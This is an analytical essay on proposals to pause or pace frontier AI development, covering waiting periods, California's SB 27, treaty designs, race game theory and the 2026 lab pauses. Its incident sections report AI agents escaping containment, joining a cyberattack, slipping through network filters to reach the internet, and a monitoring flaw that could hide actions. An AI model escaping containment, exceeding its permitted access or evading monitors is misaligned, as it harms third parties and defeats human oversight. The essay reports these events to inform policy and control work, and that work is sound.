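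Exceptions make a waiting period harder to enforce. Safety researchers need the newest model most, because its faults are the ones they have to find. But if they can use it immediately, a company can again label its capability research as safety research. The AI Futures Project suggests combining a waiting period with a minimum share of the company's compute for published safety research, and banning safety research on the rest.

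### Is a 14-day wait worth anything?

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, wrote that the inadequacy of the 14-day offer "very nearly makes me speechless". He optimistically supposed that Anthropic was six generations of Claude away from losing control and that no progress would happen during each wait. Six 14-day waits would then gain 84 days. Gould and Bostock's estimate is less than half that, because in their model research continues during the wait.

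Häggström earlier compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. He now thinks Amodei is offering to slow down to about 85 km/h. He also objects that Amodei supports a longer wait if it is required by law but won't adopt one unilaterally. In his view, a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid that outcome, whatever its competitors do.

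Lifland also wants a longer wait, but he calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and thinks it is useful practice. The AI Futures Project made the same argument in August, when all its members supported trying moderate measures so that companies and officials would know how to apply stricter ones.

The reply is a good one if a longer rule follows, because it is better to discover mistakes in a two-week trial than after a nine-month rule has become law. Anthropic would have to work out which upgrades count as new models, which research aims to improve capability, and how to keep staff from using the model too early. The trial is worthwhile as practice, though the delay is about as small as Häggström says. Others could learn from it only if there were a public account of how many exceptions staff asked for and whether the wait changed their work.

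### A bill that would do both

In December 2026, the California senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, which would impose both a compute cap and a waiting period from 1 April 2027. The bill leaves the cap's percentage and the waiting period's number of days blank. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) strongly support the bill, and they have advised one of its sponsors, but they found several ways around it.

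The waiting period would apply only to models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Algorithms are improving so quickly that a new model just below that threshold can probably outperform a larger one from several months earlier. A company could therefore use its newest small models for research, and the wait would barely slow it down. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption for smaller models. They also worry that start-ups could use the newest frontier models for AI research without any wait, and that the results would get back to the big companies.

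The cap has its own weaknesses. It would apply to companies that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year. Each could choose how to count its computing operations, so a company with several kinds of chip could assign its research to whichever made the reported share smallest. Companies would not need to have their figures independently verified until October 2028, 18 months after the cap began.

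## What happened when AI development was actually paused?

California's SB 27 would not take effect until April 2027, but some frontier AI work has already stopped for short periods. In 2026 OpenAI paused training twice and Anthropic paused it once, and the US government took Anthropic's two most advanced models offline.

| Case | What stopped | How long | Who decided | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
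| Anthropic's two best models | Everyone's use of them | 19 days, from 12 June | US Commerce Department | At once |
| OpenAI's first pause | Some reinforcement learning, and other research jobs | Two weeks from late July; longer for some work | OpenAI | In outline by 30 July, in detail on 18 August |
| Anthropic's pause | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks in the summer | Anthropic | Around 1 September |
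| OpenAI's second pause | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Up to 11 days, ending on 1 October | OpenAI | 25 September |

### Nineteen days without Anthropic's best models

On 12 June, after a way around Fable 5's safeguards was discovered, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The government lifted the restrictions on 1 July.

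The order worked quickly because Anthropic kept the weights on servers it controlled, so it could cut off every customer at once.

The order stopped people from using two models, but Anthropic could still train others. METR found in the autumn that Anthropic's progress had sped up, so if the order slowed the company's research at all, the effect was too small to notice by then.

The government didn't explain why it lifted the restrictions, so outsiders can't tell whether the 19 days made the models safer. Anthropic may have fixed the weakness, or officials may have decided it mattered less than they had feared.

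### OpenAI's first pause

OpenAI's first pause followed the Hugging Face break-in. Thousands of OpenAI's agents escaped their closed test environment and hundreds of them took part in the attack, Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*. An internal service that the agents were misusing had already broken down on 4 July, and OpenAI began handling this as a security incident the next day, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI did not discover the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July.

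The agents don't seem to have had a long-term plan. Redwood Research, a safety group that OpenAI brought in to investigate, thought they were trying to get a better score, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI's own investigation found its training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour. If so, better containment would solve only part of the problem.

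The phrase "two-week pause" describes only some of what stopped. In its August statement, OpenAI described stoppages of different lengths:

- Right after the incident, it stopped its frontier models from running research jobs that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then went through the remaining jobs one by one.
- For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release.
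- On 18 August its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold, as were many jobs involving Astra, its next major model. OpenAI was testing its safeguards on smaller runs first.

OpenAI said it slowed down because of the break-in and evidence that Astra might have reached the company's Critical threshold for hacking ability. It reached that conclusion about Astra on 7 August, well into the two-week pause, so the break-in probably caused the pause, and Astra helps explain why some work stayed on hold afterwards. In *Path to Astra* on 1 September, OpenAI concluded that the model did meet the threshold. The company strengthened its safeguards and kept preparing the release, so it didn't treat crossing its highest danger threshold as requiring a lasting stop.

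The company used the pause to isolate risky jobs from the internet and from each other, and to extend its monitoring, which had not covered every training run in which a model used tools. The new system was meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Staff then had 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm, and were expected to pause the work if they couldn't.

### The second pause

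About a month after OpenAI announced these safeguards, an agent got past them. On 20 September, during training on a search task, it was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the network filters and sent questions to a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

The monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the run. Under the August rule, staff should have stopped it more than an hour and a half sooner unless they could show that nothing was wrong. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company's kill switch had failed.

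OpenAI then halted all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any work in which those models used tools. It said its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The safety case had also assumed, correctly, that monitoring would detect a successful attempt. This shows how a safety case can trigger a pause. When one of its stated assumptions proves false, the argument for continuing no longer holds, and nobody has to estimate the chance of a catastrophe first.

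OpenAI said it would resume training once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tried again to break its own defences. Its engineers added two independent barriers to the network. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that teams of AI agents then tried to break out and found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. The agents also found a serious flaw in Brotli, a compression tool used in much web software, and corrected versions are now available, so the pause improved security for some people outside OpenAI too.

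OpenAI says the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. It stopped the affected run first and decided on the wider halt later, so most of its frontier work was paused for less than 11 days.

### Anthropic's pause

Just before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic still said its existing safeguards made a slowdown unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks.

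The cause was similar. Anthropic had reported two incidents in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. According to Nolan, the model continued to treat its environment as a simulation after encountering evidence that it was connected to the live internet. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. It also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. It had moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April.

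### The new rules at OpenAI

On 18 November the company published its current rules in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model now passes through three stages, and the company reviews both the model and its safeguards before it moves from one to the next. 日本時事新聞 describes them in detail:

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Research | A closed environment with no live internet | Isolation and monitoring |
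| Use by staff | The internet, staff messages, OpenAI's source code and internal systems | Alignment, filters and monitoring |
| Public release | Whatever customers connect it to | Alignment, filters and investigation of misuse |

OpenAI relies on isolation in the first stage because it doesn't think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Models at that stage have not finished their safety training, and they take huge numbers of actions that no person checks individually. Research can also involve more agents at once than ordinary use. OpenAI ran 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

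A new central system called Control Room addresses the slow stop in September by cutting off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. It works on the servers that run the model, so it doesn't depend on each researcher having written an off switch into their program. If Control Room itself breaks down, frontier research jobs stop too. It doesn't shorten the time staff spend deciding whether to give the order, although OpenAI now also stops a job automatically if its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

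The riskiest step may now be moving a model from research to use by staff. The ban on internet access ends at that point, which OpenAI calls a major change in risk. The company's safety advisers may check the decision, and a board committee oversees the process, but no outsider has to approve it.

### Are the models safer now?

OpenAI is probably better at noticing an escape than it was in July. Staff took about two weeks after the first security incident to discover the attack on Hugging Face, whereas the monitors caught the September agent within minutes. The September agent also did much less damage, but some of the difference may be luck, because it was working on a search task while the July agents were practising cyberattacks. The September incident may not have been the only one. Kahn reports that Transluce found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency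 exchange on 19 and 20 September.

In another test, from July, OpenAI took a model that had misbehaved inside the company and replayed some of those situations with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. This is encouraging, but OpenAI used only a small set of situations that it already knew about, and it assessed the results itself.

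In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but Reuters noted in October that the two groups had not verified the fixes.

All of this concerns containment and monitoring. OpenAI also says it now applies its alignment methods at more stages of training, but there is no good public evidence that the pauses themselves made its models better aligned. A few weeks is enough to repair a network, but Amodei's argument for slowing down is about what alignment researchers could learn in an extra year or two, which none of these pauses tested.

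### What did the pauses cost, and did rivals gain?

In August OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its frontier research, without giving a figure. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) later described pausing its most capable models as a competitive disadvantage. The clearest figure is for monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work. Because monitoring will continue long after the pauses, it may end up costing more than they did.

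Benchmarks are too imprecise to show how much progress OpenAI lost. Suppose that its two pauses together had set it back 25 full days, which is more than they did because other research continued. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, its models would have been able to do tasks about 17% longer without the pauses, a difference far smaller than METR's error bars.

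There is no good evidence on whether rivals gained from the pauses. Anthropic paused at around the same time as OpenAI, so comparing the two companies is weak evidence. OpenAI released Astra as GPT-6 Astra, and it scored slightly higher than Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI didn't fall far behind, though it might have been further ahead without the pauses. It is just as unclear how much the June withdrawal hurt Anthropic. Its customers could switch to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which stayed on sale, but it isn't known how many did.

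### Why a longer pause would be different

The company pauses show that a frontier developer can stop important training and restart it within weeks without collapsing, which is evidence against the claim that companies can't stop. But the conditions were unusually favourable. Each company had just had an embarrassing incident and had specific faults to repair. Its staff knew they would soon be back at work, and it could go on selling its existing models. A year-long pause would have to continue after the obvious repairs were finished, when investors and staff might start to leave.

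It is also unclear how much of this restraint was a response to the calls for pacing. Some people in the industry credited the employees' letter of 28 July. OpenAI had begun stopping risky jobs right after it discovered the attack on 20 July, so the letter can't have prompted its first steps, though it may have encouraged later ones. Politicians were also applying pressure. By 10 August members of Congress were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

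Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the summer's pauses a good first step. He told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", not only ad hoc decisions to slow down. So far, outsiders have had to rely on what the companies say about their pauses. Everyone could see in June that Anthropic's models were offline, but OpenAI had already resumed frontier training for three weeks when it announced the restart on 23 October.

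## Could rival companies and countries hold to a pause?

OpenAI and Anthropic each chose to pause in 2026 and could resume whenever they liked. In a year-long pause, each company would have to hold off without knowing for certain whether its rivals had stopped too, and the United States and China would face the same uncertainty. Whether inspections could sustain such a pause depends largely on how dangerous each side thinks the race is.

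### One race, two games

A blog post by a philosophy teacher, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, models two sides that each choose to pause or to race for superintelligence. If both pause, nothing changes. If only one races, it gets there first, and if both race, each has an even chance of getting there first. The winner either keeps control of its AI and gains at the other side's expense, or loses control, which is a disaster for both.

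Suppose winning is worth 10, losing to the rival is worth −10, and losing control of the AI is worth −90. If the chance of losing control is 5%, a side that races alone has an expected payoff of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

| 5% risk | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by racing, whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both race and end up with −4.5 when they could have had 0.

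Now suppose that both sides put the risk at 20%.

| 20% risk | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| **A races** | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

If B pauses, A now wants to pause too, because it would lose 10 by racing alone. If B races, A still prefers to race, since −18 is better than −26. This is a stag hunt, another name for the assurance game that Favaro and Clark described. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but each will chase a rabbit if they expect the other to.

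The switch happens when racing against a paused rival stops being worthwhile. If the gain from winning is *W* and the loss from losing control is *D*, this happens when the risk of losing control reaches *W*/(*W* + *D*), which here is 10/(10 + 90), or 10%. Hunter Ash, who opposes slowing AI down, claims that deterrence fails unless the risk is "well north of 50%". That would be right if losing control were only as bad as winning is good. People who think it is much worse should want a mutual pause at a much lower risk.

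Ash also points out that countries can build nuclear weapons without using them, whereas building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act. A country that discovers a rival's cheating afterwards can't retaliate. That is a good argument for inspections that detect cheating early, but it doesn't make the situation a prisoner's dilemma rather than a stag hunt.

How much trust A needs also depends on the risk. With these payoffs and a 20% risk, A should pause if it thinks there is at least a 44% chance that B will. At an 11% risk, just past the switch, A would need to be about 90% sure, and at a 50% risk only 11% sure. If A feared losing to B more, and counted it as −30 instead of −10, the chance needed at a 20% risk would rise from 44% to 62%.

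A pause will hold only if both sides believe in the danger. If one side puts the risk at 20% and the other puts it at 1%, the second will race, and the first will race too once it realises this. Leaders may also value winning more than the public does. A commenter on the post noted that superintelligence might save an ageing leader's life, so such a leader would accept a higher level of risk.

### How a lead changes the game

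Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow one country to be ahead. In their model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. Four outcomes are possible, depending on how bad the countries think a catastrophe would be and how far apart they are:

- Both pause, because each thinks racing would be suicidal.
- Both would pause if they trusted each other, as in a stag hunt.
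- The leader pauses, and the follower races to overtake it.
- Both race, which is most likely when they are almost level.

A pause is easier to sustain when the winner of the race would gain less over the loser, and when neither side is sure it could build superintelligence at all. The temptation to sprint is strongest when rivals are nearly equal, which weakens the hope that a rival will agree to stop once it has caught up.

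Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a moratorium looks small today, but they think it is growing because experts and the public increasingly fear a loss of control. Two of the team are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised the calls for a pause and a ban. Polls are also weak evidence of what national leaders believe. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and finds that the rivals sabotage each other, even though cooperation would produce the most economic growth. The models differ mainly in the payoffs they assume, so we cannot learn from either which game the US and Chinese governments think they are playing.

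### Could companies simply agree to slow down?

Competition law is an obstacle to companies agreeing on a pause. American law forbids competitors to restrain trade unreasonably, and a promise to hold back better products could easily count. A safety motive is a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had stopped its members from competing on price, although the society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous structures. European law specifically covers agreements to limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI companies would have a much better motive than the carmakers, but they would still be agreeing to compete less on technology.

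Shared standards carry less legal risk than an agreement to slow down. Companies can usually agree on how to test a model, contain an agent or measure the compute used for research, as long as each sets its own pace. They can also lobby together for a law and ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular plan. Common measurements would help if each company preferred to pause as long as the others did too (a stag hunt), but would do little if each gained by continuing whatever the others did (a prisoner's dilemma).

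A legal mandate to pause would change the payoffs. In the 5% table, a penalty worth more than 5 would make it unprofitable to race against a paused rival, turning the game into a stag hunt. A penalty worth more than 9.5 would make pausing the better choice whatever the rival did. The $1 million fines in today's state laws are far too small, so a mandate would need penalties that grow with a company's revenue or the power to stop a training run. It would also remove the antitrust problem, since companies would be obeying a law instead of making a deal. But Chinese developers are mostly outside the reach of American law.

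### A treaty to stop the frontier

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, has drafted an agreement to close that gap. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that an American pause would buy about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China paused too, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. They would therefore have the two countries lead a coalition that eventually includes nearly everyone. It would work like this:

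1. The United States and China form an executive council, which can admit other powerful states.
2. Nobody may train a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither.
3. Governments find existing AI chips through sales records, power use, intelligence, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. They also track every new chip from the factory.
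4. Nobody may keep a cluster equivalent to more than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.
5. Inspectors with continuing physical access to the monitored chips check whether they are running existing models or training new ones.
6. Members ban research that would make general AI more capable or make cheating harder to detect.
7. Against violators, the coalition starts with diplomacy and sanctions. If those fail, members may disrupt the project by other means.

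The upper limit is a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53 and about a quarter of the compute used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. People could keep using existing models, and the draft makes exceptions for specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

Research is harder to monitor than chips. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the banned research, so governments could rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to detect it. Inspectors would also look for unfamiliar methods in the medium-sized training runs that the agreement allows, since these would suggest that someone had broken the ban.

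The drafters admit many costs and weaknesses. The agreement would give up useful AI and America's lead, and inspections could leak secrets. A covert project might succeed. A country that openly broke the agreement could restart quickly because the data centres would still exist. If the coalition had dismantled them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. The plan also assumes that progress will continue to require large amounts of compute. The thresholds are uncertain too, and MIRI's earlier *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* describes its numbers as best guesses that need more study.

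The tools for telling what a chip is doing aren't ready either. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centres to run again, which would make a treaty much less burdensome for everyone.

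In 2025, Scher and colleagues believed that the agreement they had drafted would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then. They also warned that once AI could automate a substantial part of AI research, governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. Their draft concentrates on training, but AI now does a good deal of the research at the leading companies, so the draft probably needs the more invasive controls they had hoped to avoid.

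### A treaty to slow it down

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a rival plan, which would let development continue under joint control. "We're not exactly de-growthers," the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Semafor. The group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence forever but can delay it until the world is ready, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", is a scenario in which the United States acts wisely and other countries behave as they normally would. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* how the deal would work:

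1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips and track down existing ones. The group estimates that they could find 98.5%.
2. They move the chips to data centres that each side can audit.
3. After a temporary pause, companies resume training under a capability ceiling, which both countries raise at the same rate.
4. In the mid-2030s they stop at AIs about as capable as the most brilliant people, and use them, under heavy guard, to work out how to align something smarter.
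5. They go on to superintelligence only when they are confident that it will be safe.

Throughout, companies would have to show each other and the public how they build their models. This is a radical degree of openness. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes it roughly as letting everyone see anything that one AI researcher can see and run any experiment that an AI researcher can run. If a government saw something alarming, it could propose a ban. The group would still keep the weights of frontier models private, partly because a secret project could use them to start its own intelligence explosion.

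The scenario also includes "mutually assured compute destruction". Each country would build its new data centres where its rival could easily seize them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each would destroy its own chips to keep the other from taking them, so neither could use the new data centres to win a new race. This might deter cheating, but only if leaders are willing to destroy some of their most valuable property during a crisis.

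| | MIRI's draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| **Frontier training** | Stops above 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Resumes under a rising ceiling |
| **AI research** | Governments ban the dangerous parts | Continues in public |
| **Expected length** | As long as necessary, perhaps decades | Until about 2040 |
| **Main danger** | The ban collapses or someone evades it | A dangerous model gets past the safeguards |

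The AI Futures Project prefers Plan A to a full stop mainly because it expects a full stop to collapse, plausibly within a decade or so. Alexander adds that if China hid the remaining 1.5% of its chips, it would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion with them, which gives the plan a deadline. However, *additional research for plan a* says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. Public research would also give a covert project the latest algorithms, which MIRI's ban would try to prevent from being developed.

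Whether to stop completely depends on how long a deal would last and whether stronger models would help with safety research. The AI Futures Project itself says in *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* that people should prefer a full stop if they think that the deal is stable and that training stronger AIs early on would do more harm than good.

Critics doubt that either government would sign. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has plenty of detail about making compute visible but no procedures for making decisions. If the two countries disagreed about raising the ceiling, it isn't clear who would win. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that China would like the plan because its companies get American algorithms and time to catch up, but these are the concessions Washington is least likely to accept. If the deal instead preserved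 America's lead, China would see it as containment.

Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, agrees that China won't accept permanent second place and thinks the United States must be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. Such a threat could give China more to lose by refusing, but it could also convince China that it needs its own chips and models.

### Can the United States afford to slow down?

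In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Forethought, October 2026), Parrack argues that it can. Parrack thinks America's lead in chips matters more than how many months its models are ahead, which is how most people measure its advantage. The paper estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power as China. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the United States 77% of capacity and China 12%, a ratio of about 6.4 to 1. The two estimates may use different methods, so the difference between them doesn't prove that the gap has grown.

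A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that, if their models are equally good, this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast, because extra chips help less than proportionally. The American company could match its rival's research speed with about 29% of its own compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers.

The gap between countries is even larger. Suppose China has 1 unit of compute and uses half of it for research, while the United States has 9 units and also uses half a unit for research. China has 0.5 units left to run its models, and the United States has 8.5, or 17 times as much. If three American companies each used half a unit for research, the United States would still have 15 times as much left. Parrack thinks this would give the United States many more AI workers, including enough to assign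 several AI defenders to each Chinese attacker.

Parrack also doubts that racing is much faster, because accidents and forced pauses have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months. But Parrack's argument is about doing research at less than full speed while still deploying AI. It doesn't show that the United States could stop research entirely while China continued, since a chip advantage can't speed up research that has stopped.

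One objection is that China could pool its chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that national totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough compute in one laboratory. Its older figures suggested that China had enough chips to match the largest American training runs of the time, though a frontier model might need millions of chips by 2030. If America has nine times as much compute as China, an American company would need more than a ninth of America's total to exceed a fully pooled Chinese project. The table uses the same square-root rule as above, and its last three rows are illustrative.

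| Situation | American company's compute advantage | Research speed compared with China's |
|---|---|---|
| Parrack's estimate | 3.5 times | 1.9 times |
| The Chinese company triples its compute | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| China pools everything; the American company has a fifth of US compute | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| China pools everything; the American company has a tenth of US compute | 0.9 times | 0.95 times |

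Full pooling is an extreme case, because China would have to take chips from every other company and customer. But even partial pooling would reduce the company-level advantage, and the United States would have less room to slow down if it refused to pool its own chips.

The second row shows how much Parrack's case depends on export controls. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, concludes that export controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, accuse Washington of knowingly protecting loopholes that China can exploit. Policy is also unsettled. In December, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described the United States as facing a choice between a transactional deal with China and robust enforcement.

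China can also learn from American models through distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's outputs. Anthropic wants American policymakers to disrupt what it calls China's "distillation attacks". Thieves could also take a model's weights or a company's algorithms. Parrack accepts that an American lead in models is "functionally illusory" if China can copy it overnight, but sees this as a reason for pacing, because it would give companies time to improve their security.

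Stealing a model wouldn't give China more chips, so China would run far fewer copies of it than American companies would. The AI Futures Project argues that a domestic slowdown would also slow China, because American companies would have less capable models to copy. Both points suggest that the US could slow down modestly without China gaining too much ground, provided that American companies use the time to protect their weights.

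### What governments say about a joint slowdown

President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote both in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). They think a race could go wrong for the United States in three ways: it could lose, it could end up in a war, or everyone could lose control of the AI. They worry about war partly because nobody can count AI capability the way they count missiles, so both sides might expect to win. Fear of a sudden breakthrough could also make leaders quicker to attack in a crisis.

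Rendall and colleagues judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". President Xi has mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a speech. That fits the stag-hunt account, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to, though a remark in a speech commits China to very little. Chinese companies are certainly trying to catch up, but a country can do that without wanting to be first to superintelligence. If Rendall and colleagues are right, loud American promises to win the race might lead China to start racing.

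Anthropic thinks the United States is most likely to engage China successfully on safety if it has defended its lead in compute. This is plausible, since China has more reason to bargain when it is behind. But the view is also convenient for Anthropic, an American company with Chinese competitors, and Salib expects China to reject a policy of permanent American superiority.

Governments could start with smaller steps. IFP recommends using the existing US–China dialogue on AI to write joint guidelines for rapid capability growth and to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. A hotline for AI incidents could keep one country from mistaking the other's runaway agents for an attack, though it wouldn't limit anyone's training. Britain called in late November for an agreement through the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's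 advanced AI chips, isn't a member, so a serious limit on compute would need partners outside the group.

### Would enforcing a pause take a surveillance state?

At the DealBook Summit in New York on 18 November, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. He would exempt specialised models, such as DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold, and let companies keep selling access to existing models. He said he used to favour narrower rules but that companies had blocked them for years, so "we're going to need a more blunt intervention". Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied that enforcing such a ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state", according to Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*.

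The usual answer is that inspectors only need to monitor large clusters of chips, because nobody trains frontier models on personal computers and inspecting a giant data centre intrudes little on anyone's privacy. This accurately describes Hendrycks's proposal today. Governments already inspect nuclear sites without searching people's homes.

MIRI's draft goes further. Its limit of 16 chips would cover many university groups and small companies, and under its research ban, officials would interview scientists about their work. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that without an agreement, a handful of people could end up in control of a superintelligence, which would be far worse for liberty. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is close will find this unpersuasive, because it accepts certain surveillance to prevent a speculative threat.

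A more serious problem for the usual answer is that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability keeps falling. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it falls each year to a third of the previous year's level. Suppose 16 H100s each run at half their rated speed of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. The table shows how long they would take to train a model that matches one needing 10<sup>26</sup> operations today, if the trend continued.

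| Years from now | Operations needed | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>26</sup> | About 400 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 44 years |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 5 years |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 6–7 months |
| 8 | 1.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> | About 3 weeks |

If today's largest models were already too dangerous to copy, watching only clusters above MIRI's limit would stop working in about six years. If the danger starts at a higher level, this approach would work for longer. The trend toward needing less compute might not hold for such small clusters, and a ban on research should slow it down, but it could also speed up without warning. One invention, the transformer architecture behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of progress.

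Scher and colleagues accept that widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued, and that monitoring them would be morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. They propose restricting research to prevent this. Alexander expects the same trend to eventually make agreements between distrustful countries impossible, because anyone could hide a few scattered supercomputers. Plan A is therefore meant to finish the safety work before then. Hodak's objection is weak against a pause of a few years, but a ban lasting decades would require governments to either police research or monitor ever smaller computers.
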